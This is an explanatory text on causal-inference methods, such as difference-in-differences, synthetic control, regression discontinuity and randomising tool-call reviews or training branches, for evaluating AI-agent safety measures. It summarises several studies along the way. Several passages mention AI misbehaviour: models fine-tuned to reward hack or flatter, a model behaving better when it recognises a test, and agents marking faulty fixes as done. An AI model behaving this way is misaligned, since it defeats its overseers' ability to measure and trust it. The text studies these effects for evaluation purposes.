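The company can observe the right-hand side, which is −10. Adding this to the adopters' starting rate of 34 gives a rate of 24 without the method. Their actual rate is 18, so the effect is −6. This is the effect on the teams that adopted the method, and it may not hold for the other six.

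The assumption permits selection bias as long as the bias stays the same size, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a review of the design. Careful teams can start with a lower rate than the others, provided their rate would still have been 12 lower in month 5 without the method. The calculation also requires that the adopters did not change their behaviour in month 0 in anticipation of the method.

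Wing, Simon and Bello-Gomez (2018) suggest in *Designing Difference in Difference Studies* that researchers name the unmeasured factors they are worried about instead of debating trends in the abstract. In the company, a difference-in-differences comparison removes the effects of a constant difference in task difficulty and of a new base model that helps all teams equally, but not the effect of a growing interest in safety among the volunteers.

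### Volunteers who were already improving faster

Suppose the volunteers' interest in safety lowers their rate by an extra 1 a month, with or without the method. Their rate in month 5 is then 13 instead of 18. They have improved by 21 and the others by 10, so the company estimates an effect of 11 when the true effect is 6. The error of 5 comes from five months of faster improvement, and it would keep growing.

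Parallel trends can also fail because of the scale on which the company measures the outcome. Suppose a better base model cuts every team's rate by a quarter, from 68 to 51 violations per 1,000 runs for hard-task teams and from 12 to 9 for routine teams. If the hard-task teams had meanwhile adopted a method that does nothing, the difference-in-differences estimate would be that the method prevented 14 violations per 1,000 runs (17 − 3). On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage changes count as equal, the estimate would correctly be zero. But if every team's rate fell by the same number of violations, the logarithmic scale would be the wrong one. According to Roth and colleagues, parallel trends will generally not hold on both scales outside special cases such as random assignment. It is often unclear which scale to choose.

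Here the company can avoid the problem by comparing hard-task adopters only with hard-task teams that have not adopted the method. This assumes parallel trends only within each kind of task, which is easier to believe, but it requires some non-adopters for each kind.

### What earlier trends can show

A company with several months of data from before the method can check whether the gap between the two groups was already growing. In the example with the eager volunteers, the volunteers' rate was 52 six months before month 0, and the other teams' rate was 58. The gap grew from 6 to 12 by month 0, and the company should not assume that it would have stopped growing without the method.

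Many researchers test for such a difference and go ahead if they find nothing significant. Roth and colleagues warn that these tests often have low power. With 1,000 runs per team per month, and chance differences between runs as the only noise, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect the volunteers' extra improvement only about 28 per cent of the time. In the other 72 per cent of cases, an analyst who relied on the test would report an effect of about 11 and say that the earlier trends looked parallel.

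Screening studies by this test can increase the bias. The data sets that pass are mostly those in which chance has hidden the divergence, for example by making the volunteers look worse in month 0 than they were. Measuring from that month then exaggerates their later improvement even more.

Even a perfect match in the past is only indirect evidence, because the assumption concerns the months after adoption. A new base model in month 3 might suit the volunteers' tasks better than the other teams', and the earlier data would not show it.

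### How far from parallel the trends would have to be

A more useful approach is to ask how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result. *Beyond Pretrends* sets out the leading version, which Rambachan and Roth published in 2023. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) writes δₜ for the difference between the two groups' untreated trends in period t, and the restriction is

|δₜ| ≤ M × (largest |δ| in any period before adoption)

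where the analyst chooses M. Setting M = 0 assumes exactly parallel trends. Setting M = 1 allows a departure as large as the worst one already seen.

In the company, the largest monthly departure before adoption was 1. If monthly departures after adoption were at most M times as large, the groups could drift apart by up to 5M in either direction over five months, and the effect lies between −11 − 5M and −11 + 5M. For M = 1 the range is −16 to −6, which includes the true effect, and for M = 2 it is −21 to −1. The range reaches zero at M = 2.2, so the method must have helped unless the groups diverged more than twice as fast after adoption as they ever had before. These figures leave out chance error, which widens the range.

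Researchers usually report results for several values of M. *Heart Failure's First Shock and Nurse-Led Chronic Care* (2026) plans intervals for five values between 0 and 2. The data cannot determine which value is right, so someone who knows the teams has to judge it. The largest earlier departure can also be a poor benchmark if one month was unusual, and *Beyond Pretrends* extends the analysis to averages of the earlier departures. In *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, Fenaroli (2026) derives bounds that also allow for people acting before the method starts. If there is a clear gap between the announcement and the start, she uses it to judge how much anticipation is plausible.

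### Care bundles with and without random assignment

A controlled before-and-after study compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. Medical researchers have used this design to evaluate care bundles, which are sets of three to five established practices that hospital staff carry out together, for instance to prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators. Lavallée, Gray and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of care bundles on patient outcomes*, reviewed 31 controlled before-and-after studies and six randomised trials.

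In the controlled before-and-after studies, which had a control group but no random assignment, the risk of a bad outcome with a bundle was 0.66 times the risk with usual care (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.75; 119,178 patients). In the five randomised trials that reported patient outcomes, it was 0.97 times (0.71 to 1.34; 2,049 patients). The non-randomised studies therefore suggest that bundles prevent about a third of bad outcomes, while the trials suggest almost no benefit. Lavallée and colleagues think biases in the non-randomised studies probably explain at least part of the gap.

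It is hard to say how much of it they explain. The two sets of studies did not test the same bundles on the same patients, and Lavallée and colleagues rated the certainty of all this evidence as very low. Four of the five randomised trials were at high risk of bias, and their average was probably heavily influenced by one trial that found more infections with the bundle and stopped early. The confidence interval for the randomised trials also allows for a reduction of nearly 30 per cent. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if hospitals tend to introduce a bundle after an unusually bad year, or when they are already working hard on safety. Using a comparison hospital that was in neither situation would not correct for either.

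### Teams that already use the method as controls

If teams start using the method in different months, an analyst must choose which teams to compare. Suppose the method prevents 4 violations per 1,000 runs in a team's first month and 8 in its second, while the background rate falls by 2 per 1,000 runs each month.

| Violation rate | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in month 1 | 40 | 34 | 28 |
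| Start in month 2 | 40 | 38 | 32 |
| Still waiting | 40 | 38 | 36 |

Between months 1 and 2, the new adopters improve by 6 and the waiting teams by 2, which gives the correct effect of 4. But the earlier adopters also improve by 6 over that month, because the method's effect on them is still growing. If the analyst uses them as the control group, the estimated effect is 6 − 6 = 0.

Economists call this a "forbidden comparison". Few analysts would choose it, but the usual regression includes it automatically, as the constant-effect model did for the stepped-wedge roll-out.

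Two estimators that avoid them are now widely available as software. Callaway and Sant'Anna calculate a separate effect for each starting month g and each later month t:

effect(g, t) = E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | start = g] − E[Yₜ − Y₍g₋₁₎ | start later than t]

For the earliest adopters in month 2, this gives (28 − 40) − (36 − 40) = −8, and for the new adopters (32 − 38) − (36 − 38) = −4. The analyst then averages the effects with weights that suit the decision, such as the number of teams in each group.

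Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess fit the team and month effects using only data from teams that do not yet have the method. They use those effects to predict what each adopter's rate would have been without the method, and subtract the prediction from the actual rate. Their estimator also gives −8 and −4 for the data in the table.

The two methods differ mainly in their baseline. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure from the last month before adoption, while Borusyak and colleagues in effect use the average of all the earlier months. The longer baseline reduces chance error if errors in different months are unrelated, but it adds more bias if trends are not parallel, because the earlier months are on average further from the month being estimated. For the eager volunteers, with seven months of earlier data, the estimate after five months is 11 measured from the last month and 14 measured from the average.

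In Roth and colleagues' experience, the newer estimators usually give similar answers. None of them makes teams that volunteered comparable with other teams, and the usual standard errors assume many adopters and many non-adopters, which a company with 12 teams does not have.

### Coding agents in open-source projects

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used the Borusyak estimator to study what happened when open-source projects began accepting work from AI coding agents. They dated each project's adoption to the first month with a pull request they could attribute to an agent. Most projects adopted agents in the spring or summer of 2025.

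The researchers divided the projects that adopted the agent into those with no sign of an AI-assisted code editor and those that had used one before the agent. For each adopter, they looked for up to three controls in the same programming language with a similar estimated probability of adopting the agent, given their recent activity and growth. This left 606 controls for the 401 agent-first projects and 73 controls for the 117 projects that had used an editor first.

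| Change after adopting an agent | Agent-first projects | Projects that already used an AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) per month | +36% | +3%, not significant |
| Lines of code added per month | +77% | −6%, not significant |
| Automatic warnings about likely faults | +18% | +19%, not significant |
| Cognitive complexity (how hard code is to follow) | +35% | +43% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that agents speed up development mainly when they are a project's first AI tool, and that they make code harder to maintain either way. The gap in commits between projects that had already used AI editors and those that had not is probably too large to be due to chance. But earlier AI use may not have caused it, because the projects with AI editors were also much more popular and active. A large project may absorb new code slowly whatever tools it used before.

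The selection of projects also biases the estimates of speed in favour of agents. To enter the study, an adopter needed at least ten pull requests by agents, all of which had to come in or after the month of adoption. Controls did not have to stay active. Projects that tried an agent and then went quiet were therefore likely to be excluded, while controls that went quiet were not, which makes agents look more productive. The definition of adoption also guarantees some activity in the first month, and in agent-first projects commits jumped by about 111 per cent in that month.

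For the quality measures, the main concern is trends before adoption. Agarwal and colleagues found isolated significant differences in warnings and complexity during those months. In projects with AI editors, complexity was already higher than predicted two months before the first agent pull request. They did not see a sustained divergence, but they call the differences "concerning" and list them as a limitation. They also had no measure of how heavily each project used its agent.

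In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same projects to see whether instructions for the agents made a difference. They divided the projects by whether configuration files for AI tools, such as coding rules, were stored alongside the code. After adoption, complexity rose by 53 per cent in agent-first projects without these files and by 27 per cent in those with them. An AI developer would ask a similar question about a written set of rules for its agents. But nobody assigned the files to projects, and a team that writes down rules for its agents probably also reviews code more carefully. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore present the result as a hypothesis for others to test.

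### Faults per line in 151 Java projects

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) looked at the structure of whole programs. It counted "architectural smells", such as two packages that depend on each other, which tend to make software harder to change. The final sample had 74 Java projects that had adopted agentic AI tools, judging by configuration files or commits naming an AI tool as co-author, and 77 matched projects that had not. The study covered 13 months for each project, six of them before adoption.

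Code smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7 per cent among the adopters relative to the controls (p = 0.004), because the adopters' code had grown by 12.8 per cent more than the controls'. The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1 per cent, p = 0.82), so the fall does not show that the design improved.

Larsen and Moghaddam recommend that researchers estimate the effects on a ratio's numerator and denominator separately whenever a tool may change both. This applies to the violation rate, which is the number of violations per 1,000 runs. If engineers respond to reviews by splitting long jobs, and work that used to take 1,000 runs now takes 1,250, the same 40 violations become 32 per 1,000 runs. The company would report a reduction of 8 per 1,000 runs although its agents committed just as many violations.

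Trends before adoption were flat in the Java study (p = 0.90), and a test that set the adoption date three months too early found no effect. An ordinary regression would have given only 10.8 per cent of its weight to comparisons with projects that had already adopted, so the choice of estimator mattered little here. The Borusyak estimator and another by Sun and Abraham gave almost the same result, −6.7 and −6.6 per cent.

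The missing projects are more worrying. The researchers matched 90 adopters with 90 controls but lost 16 adopters and 13 controls, mostly because the analysis software ran out of memory on large projects. Using Lee's bounds to account for these losses gives a fall in smell density of between 2.3 and 9.9 per cent, and the confidence interval around the 2.3 per cent estimate includes zero. Eight of the 90 matched controls also showed signs of AI use. And a project that adopts AI agents may be modernising in other ways at the same time, which matching on past characteristics cannot rule out.

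Larsen and Moghaddam found no evidence that agents damage software architecture within six months, but their results do not rule it out. The confidence interval for the change in the number of smells runs from a fall of about 8 per cent to a rise of about 11 per cent, so smells may have grown nearly as fast as the code.

### Building a match for one adopter

Sometimes only one team adopts a method, and no other team has the same history. Synthetic control compares the adopter with a weighted average of several non-adopters, called donors. Wing and colleagues give the example of a "synthetic California", a mixture of states without a tobacco-control programme, used to estimate what would have happened in California without its programme.

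If team 1 is the adopter, the analyst chooses a weight wⱼ for each donor j to minimise

Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)²

over the months t before the method started. No weight may be negative, and they must add up to 1. The effect in a later month is the adopter's actual rate minus the weighted average of the donors' rates.

| Violation rate | Month −2 | Month −1 | Month 0 | Month 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
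| Donor B | 48 | 44 | 44 | 40 |
| ¼ A + ¾ B | 42 | 38 | 37 | 33 |
| Adopter | 42 | 38 | 37 | 27 |

The mixture matches the adopter exactly until month 0, and the gap of 27 − 33 = −6 in month 1 is the estimated effect. Neither donor alone would have matched the adopter, because A's rate is much lower and B's fell by less over the earlier months.

With real data, the mixture never matches the adopter exactly. If it had missed the adopter's rate by about 5 in most earlier months, a gap of 6 afterwards would be weak evidence of an effect. If the adopter's rate were 90 and no donor's were above 68, no mixture could match it, and the analyst should use another design. A close match can also be misleading. With 11 donors and only six months of earlier data, the procedure may fit random variation in the adopter's rate, which does not help predict later months. A long earlier period is the best protection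 against this.

A placebo test checks whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. The analyst treats each donor in turn as if it had adopted the method, builds a synthetic version of it from the other donors, and records the gap. Donors whose synthetic versions fit poorly before the adoption date tend to show large gaps afterwards, so analysts often divide each gap by the size of the pre-adoption errors. The p-value is the share of all units, including the adopter, whose result is at least as extreme as the adopter's. With one adopter and 11 donors it cannot be below 1/12, or about 0.08, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 donors. Because the adopter was not chosen at random, the ranking is a benchmark without the guarantee that a permutation test has under random assignment.

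### Why other companies' models make poor donors

When a company adds a training step to its shared base model, none of its own teams can serve as donors, because they all use that model. Other companies' models may seem the obvious substitute, especially if an outside organisation regularly tests them all on the same tasks.

The donors, the laboratories used for comparison, have to go without the method or anything like it, but AI laboratories keep changing their safeguards. Suppose the company's training step prevents 6 violations per 1,000 runs, while in the same months the donors introduce filters and training that prevent 4. The estimated effect is then 2 violations prevented per 1,000 runs instead of 6. If the donors' measures prevent 8, the company's method appears to cause 2 violations per 1,000 runs. Neither error would be revealed by the earlier data, even if the donors matched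 the company perfectly before the method was introduced.

If laboratories changed their safeguards at unrelated times, the analyst could drop each comparison laboratory from the month it made its change onward. But when they all respond to the same incidents or copy each other's published techniques, there may be no unaffected comparison laboratory in the months being studied. Outsiders often do not know what changed or when. There are also very few comparison laboratories, and with five, the smallest possible p-value in a placebo test is one in six.

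A company may find a better comparison group in its own products that still run on the old weights, or in violations that the training step could not affect. Neither is an ideal match, but the company at least knows what else it changed.

### An AI writing tool on a petition site

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these designs to a single launch. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The company gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada full access on 2 October, and users in Australia about eleven weeks later. It chose this order for its own reasons, but Australia served as a control in the meantime.

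The researchers collected 1.5 million petitions. They compared the eleven weeks with a 65-week baseline and left out the 26 weeks in between, when the site was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. Using a classifier they built, they estimated that the tool wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access.

Access to the tool made the median petition 54 words (49 per cent) longer and raised its reading level by about one and a half school grades. Petitions also became more alike. But the share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). The tool may therefore have lowered this share or left it unchanged, and it is unlikely to have raised it by more than about one point.

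With only one control country, anything that affected petitions in Australia alone would look like an effect of AI. The baseline ended half a year before the full launch, so the trends also had to stay parallel for a long time. Corpus and colleagues therefore built a synthetic control that also included New Zealand and India, and its results agreed with the main ones.

The study did not use difference-in-differences for the number of people writing petitions, because the countries' earlier trends in participation differed. Instead, it used a version of the interrupted time series to forecast the number from the earlier data, and the actual figure fell within the forecast range. It is sensible to change the design for a single outcome in this way when the comparison group fails a check on earlier trends for that outcome.

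Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition, to check whether the tool had merely attracted different writers. The second petition was 39 per cent longer among writers who gained access between the two, compared with 6 per cent longer among those who never had access. This supports the main result for length, but the evidence on comments is less clear. Second petitions did worse in every group, which the researchers attributed to regression to the mean. The odds of a comment fell by 25 per cent for writers who gained access in between, but by 34 per cent for those who had it both times. If gaining access had caused the decline, the second group should not have had the larger fall.

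Before the launch, long petitions with a varied vocabulary had tended to succeed. The tool led to more petitions of this kind but did not make petitions more successful. A developer could be similarly misled by judging a training step by how often a model cites its safety rules. Even if models that cite the rules have broken fewer of them so far, training a model to cite them more may not make it break fewer.

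### A threshold for review

Suppose software gives each planned run a risk score from 0 to 100, and a company requires a person to review every run scored 70 or above. For simplicity, assume that the number of violations per 1,000 runs without review equals the score, and that review prevents 20 violations per 1,000 runs.

If scores are evenly spread, the reviewed runs have an average rate of 85 − 20 = 65 and the unreviewed runs one of 35. Reviews seem to cause 30 violations per 1,000 runs, because the company reviews the riskiest work. Regression discontinuity looks only at the threshold, c:

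effect at c = (rate just above c) − (rate just below c) = 50 − 70 = −20

A run that scores 69.9 is almost as risky as one that scores 70.1, but only the second gets a review because the threshold is 70. There are never enough runs exactly at the threshold, so the analyst fits a line to the runs on each side and measures the gap between the lines at 70. Comparing the averages of runs within 5 points of the threshold would give 52.5 − 67.5 = −15, but this difference is distorted because the runs above the threshold are slightly riskier.

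The design assumes that without reviews the violation rate would have changed smoothly at 70. That assumption fails if the company also gives runs above 70 fewer permissions, or monitors them more closely and so records more of their violations. If some runs above 70 are not reviewed, or some below 70 are, the analyst can divide the jump in the violation rate at 70 by the jump in the share of runs reviewed, as in an encouragement design.

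The result is a local effect, meaning that it applies only to runs with a score near 70. The company needs this result to decide whether to lower the threshold to 65. It does not show what reviews achieve at 95, where the agents' plans may be too complicated for a reviewer to follow, or at 10, where there is little to prevent. The design also uses only a small part of the data. Using runs within 5 points of the threshold, an analyst would need about 8,800 on each side for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall from 70 to 50. Getting that many would take nearly 180,000 runs across all scores.

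The greatest danger is that teams adjust their scores to avoid review. An engineer who knows the rule can describe a task more blandly, or split it in two, until it scores 69. Suppose 1,000 runs would score just above the threshold and 1,000 just below, but engineers move 200 from above to below. If they move the riskiest work, with a rate of 130, the rate just below rises to 80. The 800 runs that remain above would have a rate of 55 without review and 35 with it. The estimated effect is then −45 instead of −20. If engineers instead move harmless work, with a rate of 20, to avoid waiting for review, the estimate is about +1, and the reviews appear to have no benefit.

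Moving scores can be detected here because there are now 1,200 runs just below the threshold and 800 just above. The company should plot the number of runs at each score before it looks at violations, and distrust the design if the number drops suddenly at 70. The plot would not reveal the problem if some engineers moved runs below the threshold while others moved as many above it. A safer approach is to have software calculate the score from the request itself, record it before anybody can revise the request, and hide the exact threshold from the people and agents whose runs are scored.

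## Randomising runs, decisions or trained models instead of teams

A company that reviews only runs above a certain risk score already treats some of a team's runs differently from others. It can also let every team keep the method and randomise something smaller than a team, such as which runs get an extra review or which copies of a model go through a training step.

Comparing runs within teams also takes far less data than comparing teams. If the invented company tosses a coin for each of 12,000 runs, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 3.4 violations per 1,000 runs, compared with nearly 16 when it assigns whole teams. Each team contributes runs to both groups, so it no longer matters that some teams have harder tasks. Detecting a fall from 40 to 34 violations per 1,000 runs takes about 31,000 runs, which the 12 teams produce in under three months.

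### Varying a method without taking it away

Where a rule requires some oversight, the company can randomise any oversight it adds beyond that. Suppose every run must have one reviewer, and the company assigns a second to a random half of the runs. If there are 34 violations per 1,000 runs with one reviewer and 32 with two, the second reviewer prevents 2 violations per 1,000 runs. The company needs this number to decide whether a second reviewer is worth the money. It can't use the number to estimate the effect of the first reviewer, who has probably already caught the obvious violations.

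The company can also compare two versions of the method, for example by showing reviewers the agent's full log for some runs and a short summary for others. Every run still gets a review, so hardly anybody will object. But if the two versions lead to the same violation rate, they may be equally good or equally useless, and the company would need to compare them with runs that get no review to find out which.

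That comparison is possible in offline copies. The company copies real tasks and files into a sealed environment and has the agent do each task twice, once with reviews and once without. Differences in difficulty cancel out because both groups contain the same tasks, and a violation hurts nobody. The company has to run the agent again instead of rereading old logs, because once a reviewer has changed a command, the rest of the log depends on that change. However, a copy lacks live customers and data that changes during the run, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would at work.

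### Switching by time period

Randomising each run separately works badly if runs compete for the same reviewers, or if engineers apply what they learnt from a reviewed run to the next one. The company can instead give all 12 teams extra reviews in the same randomly chosen weeks and no extra reviews in the other weeks. Researchers call this a switchback design.

Its main weakness is carryover. Suppose half the benefit lasts for a week after the reviews stop, because engineers still remember the reviewers' advice. Leaving the background trend aside, a week without reviews then has a rate of 37 if it follows a week with them and 40 if it does not. With a separate coin toss for each week, the weeks without reviews average 38.5 and those with reviews 34, so the estimated effect is 4.5 instead of 6. Strict alternation reduces the estimate to 3, because every week without reviews follows a week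 with them. The company can exclude the first days of each period, use longer periods, or estimate the carryover as a separate term in a regression, but all three make the estimate less precise.

The company can keep the background trend from favouring one condition by dividing the calendar into pairs of weeks and tossing a coin to decide which week in each pair has the reviews. Because all the teams switch together, the number of pairs limits how low the p-value can be. Nine pairs allow 512 schedules, so the lowest possible p-value is 2 in 512, or about 0.004. The company would therefore need at least 18 weeks to get below 0.005.

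In *Instant Software Factories*, Jiang and Lysenko (2026) plan experiments of this kind on two groups of coding agents that maintain software at their company, Socket, but they have no results yet. One experiment would alternate each area of the software between specialist and generalist agents. Another would compare fixed and adaptive work schedules by randomising within pairs of weeks, with terms for trend and carryover. A third would randomise individual pull requests to face extra tests hidden from the agents. At least 5.6 per cent of the issues that agents had marked as fixed had faulty fixes, and Jiang and Lysenko calculate that they would need more than 800 fixes in each group, or about three months, to detect a halving of this share.

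### A coin toss at every tool call

A company can also randomise decisions within a run. The idea comes from the micro-randomised trial, which mobile health researchers use to test repeated prompts to the same person. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used one in a psychotherapy class. After each practice session with an AI, students got one of four review activities, chosen at random with equal probability, so each student could provide data on more than one activity.

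In *Knowing When to Intervene*, five researchers at Stanford University apply the design to AI agents. Their main example is τ-bench Retail, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent serves a shop's customers and has to follow the shop's policies. The agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to other software, for example to cancel an order. Each run goes as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The test software holds it back and records the run so far.
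2. The software assigns the call to review or to direct execution, each with a probability of 1/2.
3. If the call goes to review, a second AI model reads the shop's policies, the conversation and the proposal. It can approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer.
4. The agent continues, and its next proposal gets a new coin toss.
5. At the end, the software records whether the agent completed the task successfully.

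### What "the effect of a review" can mean

The effect of reviewing one call depends on what happens to later calls. Let h be the history of the run up to the decision, and let π be the rule that decides on later reviews. The effect of a review at that point is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | h]

where Y(1; π) is the final outcome if the current call gets a review, Y(0; π) is the outcome if it does not, and π applies from then on in both cases.

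Suppose, setting aside the invented company's usual figures, that each run contains two risky commands. In 40 of every 1,000 runs, the agent has misunderstood its task, which leads to a violation unless a review catches the mistake. Each review has a 50% chance of catching it. There are then 40 violations per 1,000 runs with no reviews, 20 with one review and 10 with two.

| Quantity | Calculation | Effect on the violation rate | What the estimate requires |
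|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the first command, with the later review random | (20 + 10)/2 − (40 + 20)/2 | −15 | Randomisation |
| Reviewing the first command, with no later review | 20 − 40 | −20 | Randomisation and, in long runs, a model |
| A policy of reviewing both commands, compared with no reviews | 10 − 40 | −30 | Randomisation and, in long runs, a model |

A company deciding whether to review all risky commands needs the last figure. If it used the first instead, it would underestimate the benefit by half.

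The effect with later reviews random needs no model of how the agent behaves, because the experiment created exactly those conditions. For each decision, the researchers calculate

m₁ − m₀ + (A/e)(Y − m₁) − ((1 − A)/(1 − e))(Y − m₀)

and average the results. A is 1 if the call got a review and 0 if not, e is the probability of review (here 1/2), and Y is the outcome of the run. m₁ and m₀ are forecasts of the outcome with and without a review, from a machine-learning model trained on other runs. The last two terms correct the forecasts with what actually happened. Because e is known, the average is right even if the forecasts are poor, though poor forecasts make it less precise. The calculation still assumes that one run does not affect another.

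The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few runs follow the relevant policy by chance. If ten more tool calls follow a decision, the chance that none of them gets a review is 1 in 1,024. The researchers therefore assume that a review's effect is a sum of contributions from recorded features, such as which tool the agent wants to use and whether an earlier call failed. They use this model to subtract the effects of reviews the policy would not have made and add the effects of reviews it would have made. If the effect also depends on something they did not record, both the estimate and its confidence interval can be wrong.

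### Results in a simulated shop and on a simulated phone

For τ-bench Retail, the researchers collected 2,280 randomised runs with each of two agents, one based on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and the other on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing calls to cancel an order or change its items improved the success rate, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For the Claude agent, reviewing calls that only looked something up had almost no effect on average, although reviewing look-ups of account details helped.

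The researchers then checked the model-based estimates against direct runs, which few studies of this kind can do. They chose nine policies that each reviewed only one type of call, and ran the GPT-5 nano agent 456 times under each. Both the direct runs and the model-based estimates indicated that all nine policies did better than never reviewing. For eight of the nine, the direct estimate fell inside the 95 per cent confidence interval of the model-based estimate.

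This is good evidence that the model was not badly wrong for these policies, but the check could easily miss a modest error. With 456 independent runs, a success rate has a standard error of up to 2.3 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a larger one. The check also covered only policies for a single type of call, and a policy that combined several types might be harder to predict.

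ToolSandbox, the other set of tasks, simulates a phone with contacts, messages and reminders, and its score allows partial credit. Reviewing a call to the tool that builds a timestamp from a date and a time raised the GPT-5 nano agent's score by 6.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the whole category of time and calculation tools, the effect was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). Both figures are effects of a single review when later reviews are assigned at random, so neither measures the gain from always reviewing such calls.

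The researchers suggest that the timestamp tool is a candidate for targeted review, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. They examined 49 groups of calls, so we would expect two or three of the intervals to exclude zero by chance even if reviews had no effect. An effect that stands out among so many is also likely to be an overestimate. *Knowing When to Intervene* recommends a separate randomised trial, with the comparison fixed in advance, before anyone relies on such a result.

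The paper lists other limits too. The agents were relatively small models on tests that the strongest models may already find easy, and the researchers chose the features in their model by hand. Reviews could happen only at fixed points, such as a proposed tool call. In real work, the best time to intervene may be when an agent contradicts itself or becomes overconfident, which software would have to detect reliably.

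Randomising each call separately also requires many more runs if the company is counting violations. If a run has ten tool calls, and reviewing all of them prevents 6 violations per 1,000 runs, reviewing one call per run prevents an average of 0.6. Detecting that effect would take about 310,000 runs, ten times as many as comparing fully reviewed runs with unreviewed ones. Randomising every call is therefore a poor way to find out whether reviews work at all, but it can help a company decide where to use them.

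### Branching a model's training

For a training step, the smallest unit a company can randomise is a trained model. The company starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and continues training in two branches, one with the method and one without. It keeps everything else the same, including the other training data, the settings and the computing power.

The branch without the method, the control, should also be trained past the checkpoint. If the method adds 10,000 examples of good conduct, the control branch should get 10,000 ordinary examples of similar length. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the good-conduct examples with the effect of further training, which can change a model whatever the examples contain.

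*PRISM* (2026), a study of how to organise groups of AI agents, shows how much the control branch can matter. It trained each version three times from the same checkpoint, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training. In the control branch, ordinary further fine-tuning lowered the average test score from 83.0 to 82.3. The new method scored about 85.5, which is 2.5 points above the checkpoint but 3.2 points above the control branch. The scores measure ability rather than conduct, but the same problem arises with violation rates.

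### Why one model per branch is not enough

Even with a million tests each, one model with the method and one without are a sample of only two, and part of the gap between them may be luck in training. With k models in each branch and n test runs per model, the standard error of the difference between the branches is

√[2(σ²/k + s²/(kn))]

where σ is the spread between models trained in the same way and s is the spread between runs of one model. More tests shrink only the second term. In the table, the violation rate is about 40 and σ is assumed to be 8 violations per 1,000 runs.

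| Models per branch | Test runs per model | Standard error, violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 11.6 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 2.1 |

When there is only one model per branch, running a hundred times as many tests barely helps. Testing ten models 1,000 times each uses the same number of tests as testing one model 10,000 times, but it reduces the standard error by more than half. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 6 requires about 30 models per branch.

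The spread between training runs can be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning models five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer that compared one model per branch could therefore credit a useless method with an improvement of 0.09.

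*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) estimates that its own comparisons would need about 11 training runs per branch to detect an effect of 6.3 percentage points on accuracy, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. In the *PRISM* experiments, results varied by only a tenth or two of a point between runs, so three runs were enough to establish a difference of 3.2 points. A company can't know in advance how much its own runs will vary, so it should first train several control models and measure how much they differ.

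Many studies skip this step because of the cost. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that testing a model on more episodes takes little compute compared with retraining it, so most of its results come from a single model. As a check, the researchers repeated the final fine-tuning several times for one of their models. This is much better than nothing, but it cannot show how much the results depend on chance in the earlier stages of training.

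### Consistency training in 108 models

Consistency training encourages a model to give similar answers when a question is reworded or asked again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested seven such methods on 108 open models, each first fine-tuned to misbehave in one of four ways, including sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Africa and Mani used five seeds for each model with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but had the resources for only one seed for each model with 70 billion.

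Their main comparison is between each model's misbehaviour before and after consistency training, so it includes effects that any further training would have. For some of the models, they also ran something close to a control branch, in which the model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most likely next word, and then trained on those answers without any scoring, selection or revision. The table compares this control with the five methods that also train a model on its own answers.

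| Training | Change in reward hacking, percentage points | Change in sycophancy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Control: own answers, no selection | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Keep the answer the model is most confident in | −2.8 | +4.2 |
| Generate answers in different ways, keep the best-ranked | −27.7 | −1.7 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | −2.0 | +4.2 |
| Have the model revise its answer | −11.6 | +7.8 |
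| Have the model score its answer | −1.5 | +6.0 |

Three of the five methods reduced reward hacking by less than the control did, although a before-and-after comparison alone would make all five appear to reduce it. The rows are not exactly comparable, because the control covered only four of the five smaller models. When Africa and Mani compared matching models and seeds, the method that generates answers in different ways reduced reward hacking by 28.9 points more than the control (p < 0.001). The three weakest methods did not differ significantly from the control.

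The control also weakens the evidence on sycophancy. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, which would be extremely unlikely if each run were an independent coin toss, but many of the runs started from the same misbehaving models and so were not independent. Compared with the control, only the method that keeps answers consistent across formats raised sycophancy significantly (by 7.2 points, p = 0.042). The control also differed from most of the methods in how it generated answers, as Africa and Mani acknowledge, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

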